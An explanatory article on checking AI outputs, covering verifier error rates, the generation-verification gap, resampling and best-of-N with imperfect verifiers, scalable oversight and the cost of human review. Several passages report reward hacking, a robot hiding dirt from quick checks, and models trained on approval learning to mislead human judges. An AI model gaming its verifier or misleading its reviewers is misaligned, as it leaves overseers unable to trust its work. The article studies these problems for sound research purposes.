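# Checking AI outputs: what human judges, proof assistants and language-model judges can and cannot verify

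## What a verifier is and why good ones are scarce

In artificial intelligence, a verifier is anything that checks whether a model's answer is right. It can be a person who reads the answer, a software test that runs code the model has written, a proof assistant such as Lean (a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language), or another model. The model being checked is called the generator. Most generators today are language models, which compose an answer piece by piece and choose each piece partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

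A verifier can select one of a generator's answers, or it can supply the reward in training, when developers adjust the generator towards the kind of answer the verifier accepted. A verifier's mistakes can therefore lead to a wrong answer being selected or train the generator to produce more wrong answers.

### One problem, two uses

A small example is counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both and should be counted once, so the answer is 47. A careless solver who counts those six twice gets 53.

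Suppose a generator attempts a problem ten times, and four of its solutions end in 47, the correct answer, while six end in 53. A majority vote would return the wrong answer. A verifier, say a second language model, then reads each solution and accepts or rejects it. It accepts three of the four correct solutions and two of the six wrong ones. A random draw from the five accepted solutions has a 60% chance of being correct, compared with 40% for a draw from all ten. Other selection rules work on the same principle. In best-of-N, the verifier scores each of N answers and the one with the highest score is selected. In resampling, the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution.

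In training, the same verdicts become rewards of 1 for each accepted solution and 0 for each rejected one. The training algorithm then changes the generator (called the policy in this setting) to make solutions like the rewarded ones more probable. This favors three sound solutions, but also the two that counted six numbers twice, while the fourth sound solution becomes less probable. A mistake in training has a more lasting effect than one in selection because it stays in the model and recurs on the next counting problem, instead of spoiling only one answer.

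A developer who already knows that the answer is 47 can replace the second model with a program that compares final numbers. Training on the result of an automatic check like this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check rejects any solution ending in 53 but still accepts one that reaches 47 through nonsense. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a paper on training models without answer keys, identifies this as a limit of judging by outcomes, and a serious one for mathematical proofs, which consist entirely of reasoning.

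A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive, and a right answer that it rejects is a false negative. The corresponding rates have fixed definitions, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, write out for a verifier V that returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject":

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that V returns 1, given that the answer is right. In the example it is 3 out of 4, or 75%.
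- The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that V returns 1, given that the answer is wrong. In the example it is 2 out of 6, or 33%.

Zhou and colleagues report the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate (FPR). Describing a verifier takes both the true positive rate (TPR) and the FPR, because either one alone is easy to perfect. For example, a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100%. Accuracy is also a poor summary, because when 90% of answers are wrong, a useless verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate. An oracle verifier, the idealised standard of comparison, has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of zero.

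### The generation-verification gap, in two senses

Pass@K, or coverage, is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of K sampled answers is right. It does not depend on the verifier. The success rate is the share of problems for which the selected answer is right. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the generation-verification gap as Pass@K minus the success rate. This is the share of problems that the generator solved at least once but for which the selection rule chose a wrong answer. The gap is zero with an oracle verifier.

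The gap between generating a right answer and selecting it can be wide. *Weaver*, a blog post by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen on the same work, describes drawing 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model from 2024, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. At least one answer was right for 82.8% of the questions, but a majority vote selected the right one for only 45.5%, a gap of 37.3 points. Taking the first answer did almost as well as the vote, at 42.9%.

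Guessing probably accounts for some of those points. GPQA Diamond is multiple choice, and anyone who guesses a hundred times among four options will almost surely hit the right one. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had higher coverage than the larger model, at 95.2%, which is hard to explain by its knowledge of science. A lucky guess raises coverage, but there is no good reasoning behind it for a verifier to find. MATH500 mostly removes guessing because its mathematics problems have no options to choose from, and the gap there was still 16.3 points for the larger model and 29.4 for the smaller.

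The phrase has a second meaning, and the two run in opposite directions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study models that filter their own answers and then train on what is left. For a generator f and a verifier g they define

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers. This is the gain that the verifier brings. In the counting example, filtering raised the share of right answers from 40% to 60%, so the gap in the sense of Song and colleagues is 20 points. In the sense of Saad-Falcon and colleagues it is 40 points, because the ten attempts did contain a right answer (100%) and the selection finds one 60% of the time. Replace the verifier with an oracle and the figures become 60 and 0. The two always add up to 60 here, the whole distance between drawing blindly and choosing perfectly: Song and colleagues measure the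 part that the verifier has covered and Saad-Falcon and colleagues the part still to go. A large gap is good news in *Mind the Gap* and bad news in the Weaver work.

The gain can be zero or negative. Song and colleagues found this for small models, such as Llama-2 7B, with nearly every way of asking the model to grade itself, even though these models answered a fair number of questions correctly. From here on, "generation-verification gap" means Pass@K minus the success rate.

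### Three demands

A good verifier should rarely accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. It should use few resources compared with generation, since selection and training both call on it constantly. It should also remain accurate when a model is optimised against it, because a generator in training will drift towards whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, a problem usually called reward hacking. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) define a verifier in nearly these words in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives a similar list of scalability, faithfulness to what the user intended, and robustness.

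Saad-Falcon and colleagues rightly complain that high-quality verifiers either don't scale, like people, or can check only limited kinds of work, like the proof assistant Lean.

People are too slow to check AI outputs at scale. To measure how well verifiers work, Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems from each of 15 models, or about 4.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a person would need some 71,000 hours, or about 35 working years, to check them, and this was an evaluation rather than a training run. Sources disagree about whether people also fail the third demand, robustness. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* counts expert review as robust. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that people can be misled, that they rate confident answers higher even when the answers are wrong, and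 that a model rewarded for approval can learn to exploit such errors. The Qwen Team's view is plausible when an expert has enough time and the task is within their ability. It is less plausible for the tasks where supervision matters most, because people give poor feedback on examples that are hard to evaluate, even with full information and plenty of time.

Lean comes close to meeting all three demands for claims that can be written in its language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, it does so quickly, and smooth prose doesn't help a bad proof pass. Its weakness is that most of what people ask of a model can't be written in that language. The counting problem can be translated without much trouble, but "This drug target is promising", an example from Reddy and Karmakar, cannot.

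Software tests take few resources to run, and the Qwen Team considers them relatively robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Their errors are mostly false positives, in which a program passes every test but is still wrong in some way that nobody thought to test.

Language-model judges can assess the widest range of outputs, including essays, proof sketches and programs, at a small fraction of what a person would cost. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe their scores as noisy, poorly calibrated and prone to false positives. *The Verification Horizon* and Reddy and Karmakar agree that such judges also lose robustness as the model being trained gets stronger.

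### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is not always far easier than producing it, though much current practice assumes it is. Sudoku is one case where checking is easier. A finished grid takes a minute to check, because every row, column and box must contain each digit once, while filling it in can take an evening. Similarly, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 is such a pair takes one multiplication. In both cases the answer contains everything the checker needs.

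Computer science has a formal version of the idea. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and P is the class it can solve within such a bound. Most specialists believe that P is the smaller class, but nobody has proved it. (When Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace the asymmetry to this distinction and call generation "provably harder" for many problems, they go further than the mathematics does for problems in NP.)

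Language models can show the same asymmetry. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model to tell Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once, from orderings of the points that only looked like cycles. On new networks, the model preferred the real cycle 99.3% of the time. It never produced a correct cycle when asked, even for the networks it had trained on. The task is artificial and has a clear standard of correctness, so the result shows only that a model can learn to check something without learning to do it.

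For plain facts, the asymmetry has a different source, which is that an answer, like a name, is easier to recognise than to recall. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a substance named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. But when further training replaced the old answer with a new one, the models stated the new answer and still confirmed both, so their confirmation was a poor check on which answer was current.

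In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) based a research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted an exception for questions with a bare yes-or-no answer, where checking the answer amounts to answering the question oneself. They argued that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to write.

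The best-known statement of the optimistic case is AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei proposes that how easily AI can be trained on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable when people agree on which solutions are good, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. For example, a competition problem is trivial to grade with an answer key, and code is quick to grade with a good set of tests.

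As evidence, Wei points out that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these are easy to verify. He also remarks that a benchmark without the first four of his properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it leaves hardly any hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Good verifiers are scarce mostly because many tasks lack the properties he lists, so the law is of little use to a developer who doesn't have a good verifier.

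Preparing a verifier also takes work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that the usual comparison is between producing a solution and checking it against a given standard. But somebody has to write that standard, and listing every acceptable answer is itself a generation task. Models that write these lists leave out correct answers without any sign that they have, and the resulting answer key rejects those answers every time they come up.

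Wei also describes tasks that take as long to check as to do, or longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet can be stated in one sentence ("Eat only bison and broccoli" is his example), but a trial to test it takes years. Any plan whose benefits come late has the same problem, because the verifier has to decide before the evidence exists. A long proof contains all the evidence, but a reader has to check every line because a single false step invalidates the proof. Research papers combine both problems. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, observes that AI now produces a full paper in minutes, while each submission takes hours of a reviewer's time.

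Software may no longer be easier to check than to write. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which a layperson can quickly confirm is working. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that coding agents have made reliably checking a complex program harder than producing it. The disagreement is largely about what counts as checking. Anyone can see that a page loads and a photo uploads, but it is much harder to establish that the program does what its owner wanted in every circumstance, including those the owner never spelled out. The paper also cites Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they do. The theorem rules out a universal checker but still allows a good check of one particular program, and the practical case for the Qwen Team's view rests much more on unstated intentions than on Rice's result.

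### Where "scalable oversight" comes from

Long before coding agents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used "scalable oversight" for the case where a designer has a proper way to evaluate a system but lacks the resources to use it often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may sweep the mess under the rug. One remedy the paper proposed was an agent that sees its real reward on only a small fraction of occasions and has to learn which quick checks predict it, and when.

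In that picture the thorough check gives the right verdict, and its only drawback is the time it takes. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used "scalable oversight" for the harder problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task requires. Even a few hours of careful inspection might not show whether such a system's output is correct. The supervision consists of labels, which accept or reject an output, reward signals, which score it, or critiques, which identify its faults. Producing any of these is a verifier's job. To study the problem before such systems existed, they adopted a design called sandwiching, in which people who lack expertise supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts grade the outcome only at the end. The experts stand in for the oracle verifier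 that nobody would have in the real case.

Both meanings remain in use. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as the reasons for scalable oversight. These problems need different remedies, because hiring more reviewers helps much less when even competent reviewers can't recognise a right answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. If most reviewers miss the same error, they will outvote those who see it, however many reviewers there are.

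## Choosing among many answers with an imperfect verifier

Generating more answers to a problem raises the chance that at least one is correct, but if the verifier often accepts wrong answers, the chance of selecting a correct one hardly changes. The value of the extra answers therefore depends on the verifier's errors and on how the selection method uses the verifier's verdicts.

Resampling stops when the verifier first accepts an answer, so an easy problem may take one or two draws and a hard problem may take hundreds. In best-of-N, the developer fixes the number of draws in advance, and the method returns an answer even if every answer in the batch is poor.

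### The ceiling on resampling

Let p be the generator's accuracy on one particular problem, that is, the chance that a single answer is right. A draw can lead to an acceptance in two ways. Either the generator produces a right answer and the verifier accepts it, which has probability p·TPR, or the generator produces a wrong answer and the verifier accepts that, which has probability (1 − p)·FPR. Resampling throws everything else away, so the chance that the returned answer is right is

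P(right, given accepted) = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. The draws are independent, so an answer that the verifier accepts on the fiftieth attempt at a problem is as likely to be right as one it accepts on the first. Allowing more draws only raises the chance that the verifier accepts something. The average number of draws until an acceptance is 1 divided by the fraction's denominator.

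| Accuracy p | TPR | FPR | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 91% | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 99% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 15% | 17.1 |

A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR. With p = 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds. Cutting the FPR to 0.01 multiplies them by 90, which gives 10 to 1. The last two rows of the table describe the same verifier, which multiplies the odds by 18. That is plenty for a problem the generator usually solves but far too little for one it solves once in a hundred tries.

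### Where the extra samples go

Any realistic set of problems mixes easy and hard ones, and resampling spends most of its draws on the hard ones. Suppose there are 100 problems, 50 with p = 0.8 and 50 with p = 0.01, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. After up to three draws per problem, resampling has returned about 50 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and nearly all the easy problems are finished. If resampling continues until every problem has an accepted answer, the later draws add about 7 right answers and 35 wrong ones. An accepted answer to a hard problem has an 85% chance of being wrong at any stage, but the first three draws produced few wrong answers because the verifier had accepted so few answers to hard problems.

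Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on computer programs. Their verifier was the tests that come with HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises. They treated HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same exercises, as the standard of correctness, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set counted as a false positive. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted them to integers, an error the original tests missed because their lists contained only integers.

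They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model, and 1,000 from one of the weakest, to get enough that passed the tests. The share of passing programs that were correct estimates the accuracy that resampling would reach with unlimited attempts. This ceiling was lower for weaker models and rose almost linearly with single-attempt accuracy. For many of the weaker models, it was below the first-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so they could not catch up by resampling against those tests, however much computation they used.

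Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests. That may be true, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without it. A model with a lower p has a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass, even if the tests catch its mistakes just as often as a stronger model's. On a problem where a weak model is right 30% of the time and a strong one 90%, the weak model needs a verifier with an FPR below 5% for 90% of its accepted programs to be right, assuming the verifier accepts every right program.

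Poor tests on some of the exercises account for most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 exercises in the analysis, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The set-up also had no false negatives, because the researchers dropped exercises in which a program passed the fuller tests but failed the original ones. The models that generated the programs are old, and a newer model would have a higher p on exercises like these, but the same arithmetic would apply to it on harder work.

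#### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer, but in practice a program with a hidden bug is often worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, then looked for the number of attempts with the highest average reward. They ignored the cost of computing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model for the job.

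Their simplified model shows why the best number of attempts is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of the exercises as easy, with an accuracy of 87%, and 42% as hard, with an accuracy of 13%. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt therefore has a 56% chance of producing a right program and an 11% chance of producing a false positive. But a rejection is evidence that the exercise is hard. The chance that it is easy falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection, and to 3% after two. A third attempt then has a 15% chance of producing a right program and a 21% chance of producing a false positive. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the generator should stop after two attempts.

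The optimum varied a good deal between models. As the number of attempts grew, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no evidence about how large the penalty for accepting a wrong program should be in any real deployment. It would be at the high end of their range for code that guards a payment system and at the low end for a throwaway script.

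#### The same rise in mathematics

Human experts found the same rise for mathematical solutions. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both accepted and rejected solutions, where fewer attempts had produced only rejections. Experts re-marked a random selection of the accepted solutions and judged 28% of them wrong where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Rao and colleagues are most concerned about lucky guesses, in which a solution reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning.

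Two language models also re-marked the solutions and reported far fewer errors than the experts. For the hardest group, the error rate was 24% according to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about half the experts' figure, and 13% according to Qwen2.5-72B. Both models' figures also rose with the number of attempts. A developer who audits accepted answers with a language model may therefore see correctly that errors become more common with more attempts, but badly underestimate how common they are.

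Rao and colleagues explain the rise by assuming a fixed FPR and taking the problem's pass rate to be 1/N when the first acceptance comes at attempt N. Taken literally, this makes the share of false positives proportional to N − 1, so it should quadruple between two attempts and five. In the experts' marking it less than doubled, so although the direction of the effect is well supported, the formula for its size is not. One likely reason for the gap is that a single acceptance in five attempts is weak evidence of a problem's difficulty, because some problems in the last group were easier ones on which the generator had been unlucky.

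### What a stricter threshold can buy

The ceiling holds for a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers at a fixed standard. Many verifiers return a score, and the developer chooses the minimum score for acceptance. Raising that threshold lowers the FPR and usually the TPR too, so the generator needs more draws to produce an accepted answer. A developer with enough computation for the extra draws can use a stricter threshold, which can raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

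How far this goes depends on the verifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. The threshold falls along the curve from the bottom left, where almost no answer passes, to the top right, where every answer does. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of resampling on a given problem depends only on p and this curve, whether the verifier is a test suite or a language model.

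As the threshold rises, TPR/FPR approaches the slope of the curve at its bottom left end, where both rates are zero. With S for this slope, the accuracy of resampling approaches

S·p / (S·p + 1 − p).

For p = 0.1, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 50% and a slope of 90 gives 91%, as in the table. If some threshold lets through a few right answers and no wrong ones, resampling at that threshold always returns a right answer and needs only a finite number of draws on average.

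The early gains from resampling come from the other end of the curve, where the threshold is low and the verifier removes only the answers with the worst scores. If those answers are all wrong, accuracy rises in proportion to the average number of draws, so an average of two draws gives twice the accuracy of one. But a verifier can be good at rejecting obviously wrong answers and still be bad at telling a right answer from the most convincing wrong one.

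Suppose two verifiers check answers to a problem with p = 0.1. At a lenient threshold, both accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so each reaches an accuracy of 25% after about three draws on average. The developer then tightens both until they accept only 30% of the right answers. If the first verifier still accepts 10% of the wrong ones, its accuracy stays at 25% and it now takes about eight draws on average. If the second accepts only 0.5% of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 87%, but it takes about 29 draws. A trial at the lenient threshold could not have revealed this difference, because both verifiers perform identically there.

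Dorner and colleagues proved this. Whatever accuracies a developer has observed up to some budget, some verifiers consistent with them would go on to reach 100% accuracy at larger budgets, while others would fall to zero. Requiring the accuracy curve to bend only downwards rules out badly behaved verifiers, but accuracy could still end up anywhere from its current level to 100%. The researchers saw a mild version of this with real models. When several verifiers checked the small model Qwen3-1.7B's answers to a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their results were similar at first but diverged as the number of samples grew.

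A pilot run with ten samples therefore doesn't justify paying for ten thousand. A developer would do better to measure the false positive rate (FPR) directly at the strictest threshold they plan to use. This is laborious because a usable estimate needs many thousands of answers that people have already labelled as wrong. If the FPR is 0.1%, the verifier accepts only about one in every thousand of them.

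### Best-of-N and the highest scores

Dorner and colleagues also found that, under weak assumptions, resampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of draws, and that the two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of draws grows. Best-of-N remains popular because the developer knows the cost in advance and the generator can produce all N answers at once, without waiting for the verifier to check each one.

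The simplest mathematical treatment of best-of-N drops the division into right and wrong answers and gives each answer a true quality and a score. Reddy and Karmakar assume that both follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of ρ between them. The true quality of an answer is then ρ times its score plus some noise that has nothing to do with the score. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so the noise averages out to zero in the chosen answer, and

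expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected highest score among N draws.

The expected highest score is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. It grows roughly like the square root of the logarithm of N, so each further gain requires many times more draws than the last. A verifier with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 achieves half the gain of a perfect one at every N. When N is very large, a verifier with correlation ρ needs about N to the power 1/ρ² draws to match a perfect verifier that uses N. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 10 this gives 10,000 draws, but the approximation is poor at such small numbers, and the exact solution is fewer than 600. Reddy and Karmakar report that the approximation overstated the number of draws needed by up to 24 times in their tests.

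In this model, a poor verifier slows progress but never does harm. In their experiment with short programs, however, choosing among too many candidates with an imperfect verifier lowered quality. A program's true quality was the share of eight input-output examples it reproduced when run, and the imperfect verifier was a simple statistical model that looked only at the program's length and which operations it contained. The average quality of the programs chosen by this verifier peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while selection by actually running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off instead of falling.

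The correlation also predicted real results badly, in both directions. In the larger program experiment, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 delivered 32% of what a perfect verifier would have at 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 delivered 74% at 32 candidates. This can happen because correlation measures how well scores track quality across all answers, while best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring one.

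#### Rising, stalling and falling

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, look at the top directly. They return to answers that are either right or wrong and treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution lies near

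μ + σ·√(2 ln m).

With few draws the mean matters most. With many draws the second term takes over, and the group with the wider spread wins, even if its average is lower. Best-of-N therefore improves and then gets worse when right answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

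This number is very sensitive to its inputs. If the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turning point comes at about 7 draws when the means differ by 1, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 2. A developer who tested the second verifier with a few hundred samples would see only improvement.

Drawing two answers instead of one improves accuracy whenever a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. For very large N, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers have the highest scores. As N grows, accuracy rises throughout if right answers lead on both counts and falls from the start if they lead on neither. If right answers usually score lower than wrong ones but their wider spread gives them the highest scores, accuracy falls before it rises.

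Even where accuracy approaches 100%, it does so slowly with an imperfect verifier. With an oracle verifier, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, so a fixed number of additional draws halves it each time. It shrinks only as a power of the number of draws when the score is imperfect, so each halving requires multiplying the number of draws by a fixed factor.

This analysis agrees with the ROC result, because the slope of the curve at its bottom left end measures how common right answers are at the highest scores, compared with wrong ones. If wrong answers reach higher scores than right ones, the slope is zero and accuracy approaches zero as N grows. The slope is infinite if right answers reach higher, and accuracy then approaches 100%. Accuracy stalls between these extremes when the ratio settles at a finite number above zero. For example, it stalls with a judge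 that gives marks from 1 to 10, because once several answers in a batch have scored 10, best-of-N can only choose among them at random.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-generator pairs from mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They scored the answers with six reward models near the top of a public ranking. Right answers scored higher on average, but under most of the reward models, wrong answers often had the larger variance, the combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. Accuracy did fall for some models on some problem sets. But a larger overall variance doesn't prove that wrong answers dominate the very highest scores, because real scores may not follow a normal distribution that far out.

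The paper also proposes a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 draws, a program fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers' scores, and ends the search once the number of draws exceeds the estimated n*. With the reward model for which accuracy fell most often, this method beat ordinary best-of-N when more draws did harm, and it used fewer draws. It didn't improve accuracy when more draws helped. If wrong answers scored higher on average, the method would mistake them for the right ones.

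### If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer

Drawing many answers can still be useful, because the ceiling comes entirely from false positives. If the FPR is zero, every accepted answer is right, and false negatives only lengthen the search. With p = 0.01 and a TPR of 0.9, the verifier accepts an answer after 111 draws on average. Halving the TPR raises that to 222. Stroebl and colleagues also make this point and give proof checkers as an example of an oracle verifier.

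It follows that a verifier for resampling should lean heavily towards rejection, more heavily than common measures of quality suggest. One such measure is Youden's index, J, which is simply TPR − FPR. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse resampling in terms of J. Rearranged, their result for the simple version gives the gain over a blind draw as

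p(1 − p)·J / (share of all answers that the verifier accepts).

The ratio of TPR to FPR matters as much as J does. For p = 0.1, a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a J of 0.8, and 50% of the answers it accepts are right. A stricter verifier that accepts only 20% of right answers and 0.2% of wrong ones has a J of about 0.2, but 92% of the answers it accepts are right. The stricter verifier needs about 46 draws on average to accept an answer, compared with about 6 for the first, which may be worthwhile when draws take little compute and mistakes have serious consequences.

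False negatives add computation, and in two situations they can also leave the user with a wrong answer or none. The first is when the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, so the search never ends or ends with a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues doubted that this happens in practice, but an answer key that omits a correct answer comes close to it if the generator always gives that answer. The second is when the budget is limited. In the batch procedure that Mukherjee and colleagues study, the system returns an arbitrary answer if the verifier accepts none, which undoes some of the benefit of a strict verifier. Returning no answer avoids this loss, if the user can do without one.

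The rarer right answers are among the samples, the closer the verifier's FPR must be to zero. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right, the FPR has to be below roughly a ninth of p, even if the verifier accepts every right answer. That means an FPR of about 1% for a generator that succeeds once in ten attempts, and about 0.01%, or one acceptance per 9,000 wrong answers, for one that succeeds once in a thousand.

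Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the verifier in *Test-Time Self-Play*. They used competitive programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved in some, but fewer than 70%, of its attempts. They checked the model's programs with real test suites and with artificial verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong programs. Generating more programs helped mainly when the verifier was strong. Strong verifiers could still find the rare correct program for the hardest problems, which the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts.

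Yoshiyama and colleagues tried to raise p instead of lowering the FPR. Their system has the model invent easier problems related to the target, along with tests, and trains the model on them before it attempts the target. This raised the share of correct programs by 35 percentage points without a verifier for the target problem. It barely helped on the hardest problems, which the model almost never solved, because the model could not invent practice problems that led to a solution.

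## Human judges and the help models can give them

Developers still rely on people when no program can determine whether an answer is right, as with a research paper or a large change to a company's code. A human judge has a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) like any other verifier. Both depend on how much time and knowledge the judge has, and a generator can raise the FPR by making its wrong answers more convincing.

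### What human checking costs

A layperson's verdict on a single case costs a few dollars. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid people $4.50 to read one short debate and decide who was right, a task they expected to take 15 minutes. At that rate of $18 an hour, spending just one minute on each of the 4.3 million answers that Zhou and colleagues collected would cost about $1.3 million. Judges with relevant skills cost more. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid students of computing and electronics up to $9 for a ten-minute verdict on a short program. Research takes far longer to check. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied only two AI-written papers because experts on the question needed days to grade them.

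When work arrives faster than people can check it, they check a smaller share of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

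People therefore commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39), which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled.

It is hard to tell what the company lost by this, because its records show comments and approvals but not which defects the reviewers caught. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to adoption. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps written comments had never prevented many serious defects, or perhaps the automated reviewers now catch them. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

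### How often human judges disagree

Wen and colleagues found that different people's verdicts on the same programs correlated more with each other (0.63) than with the programs' actual correctness (0.49). The verdicts also correlated more with a crude automatic check (0.59) than with correctness. The check accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The judges mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own, so they tended to make the same mistakes as the check.

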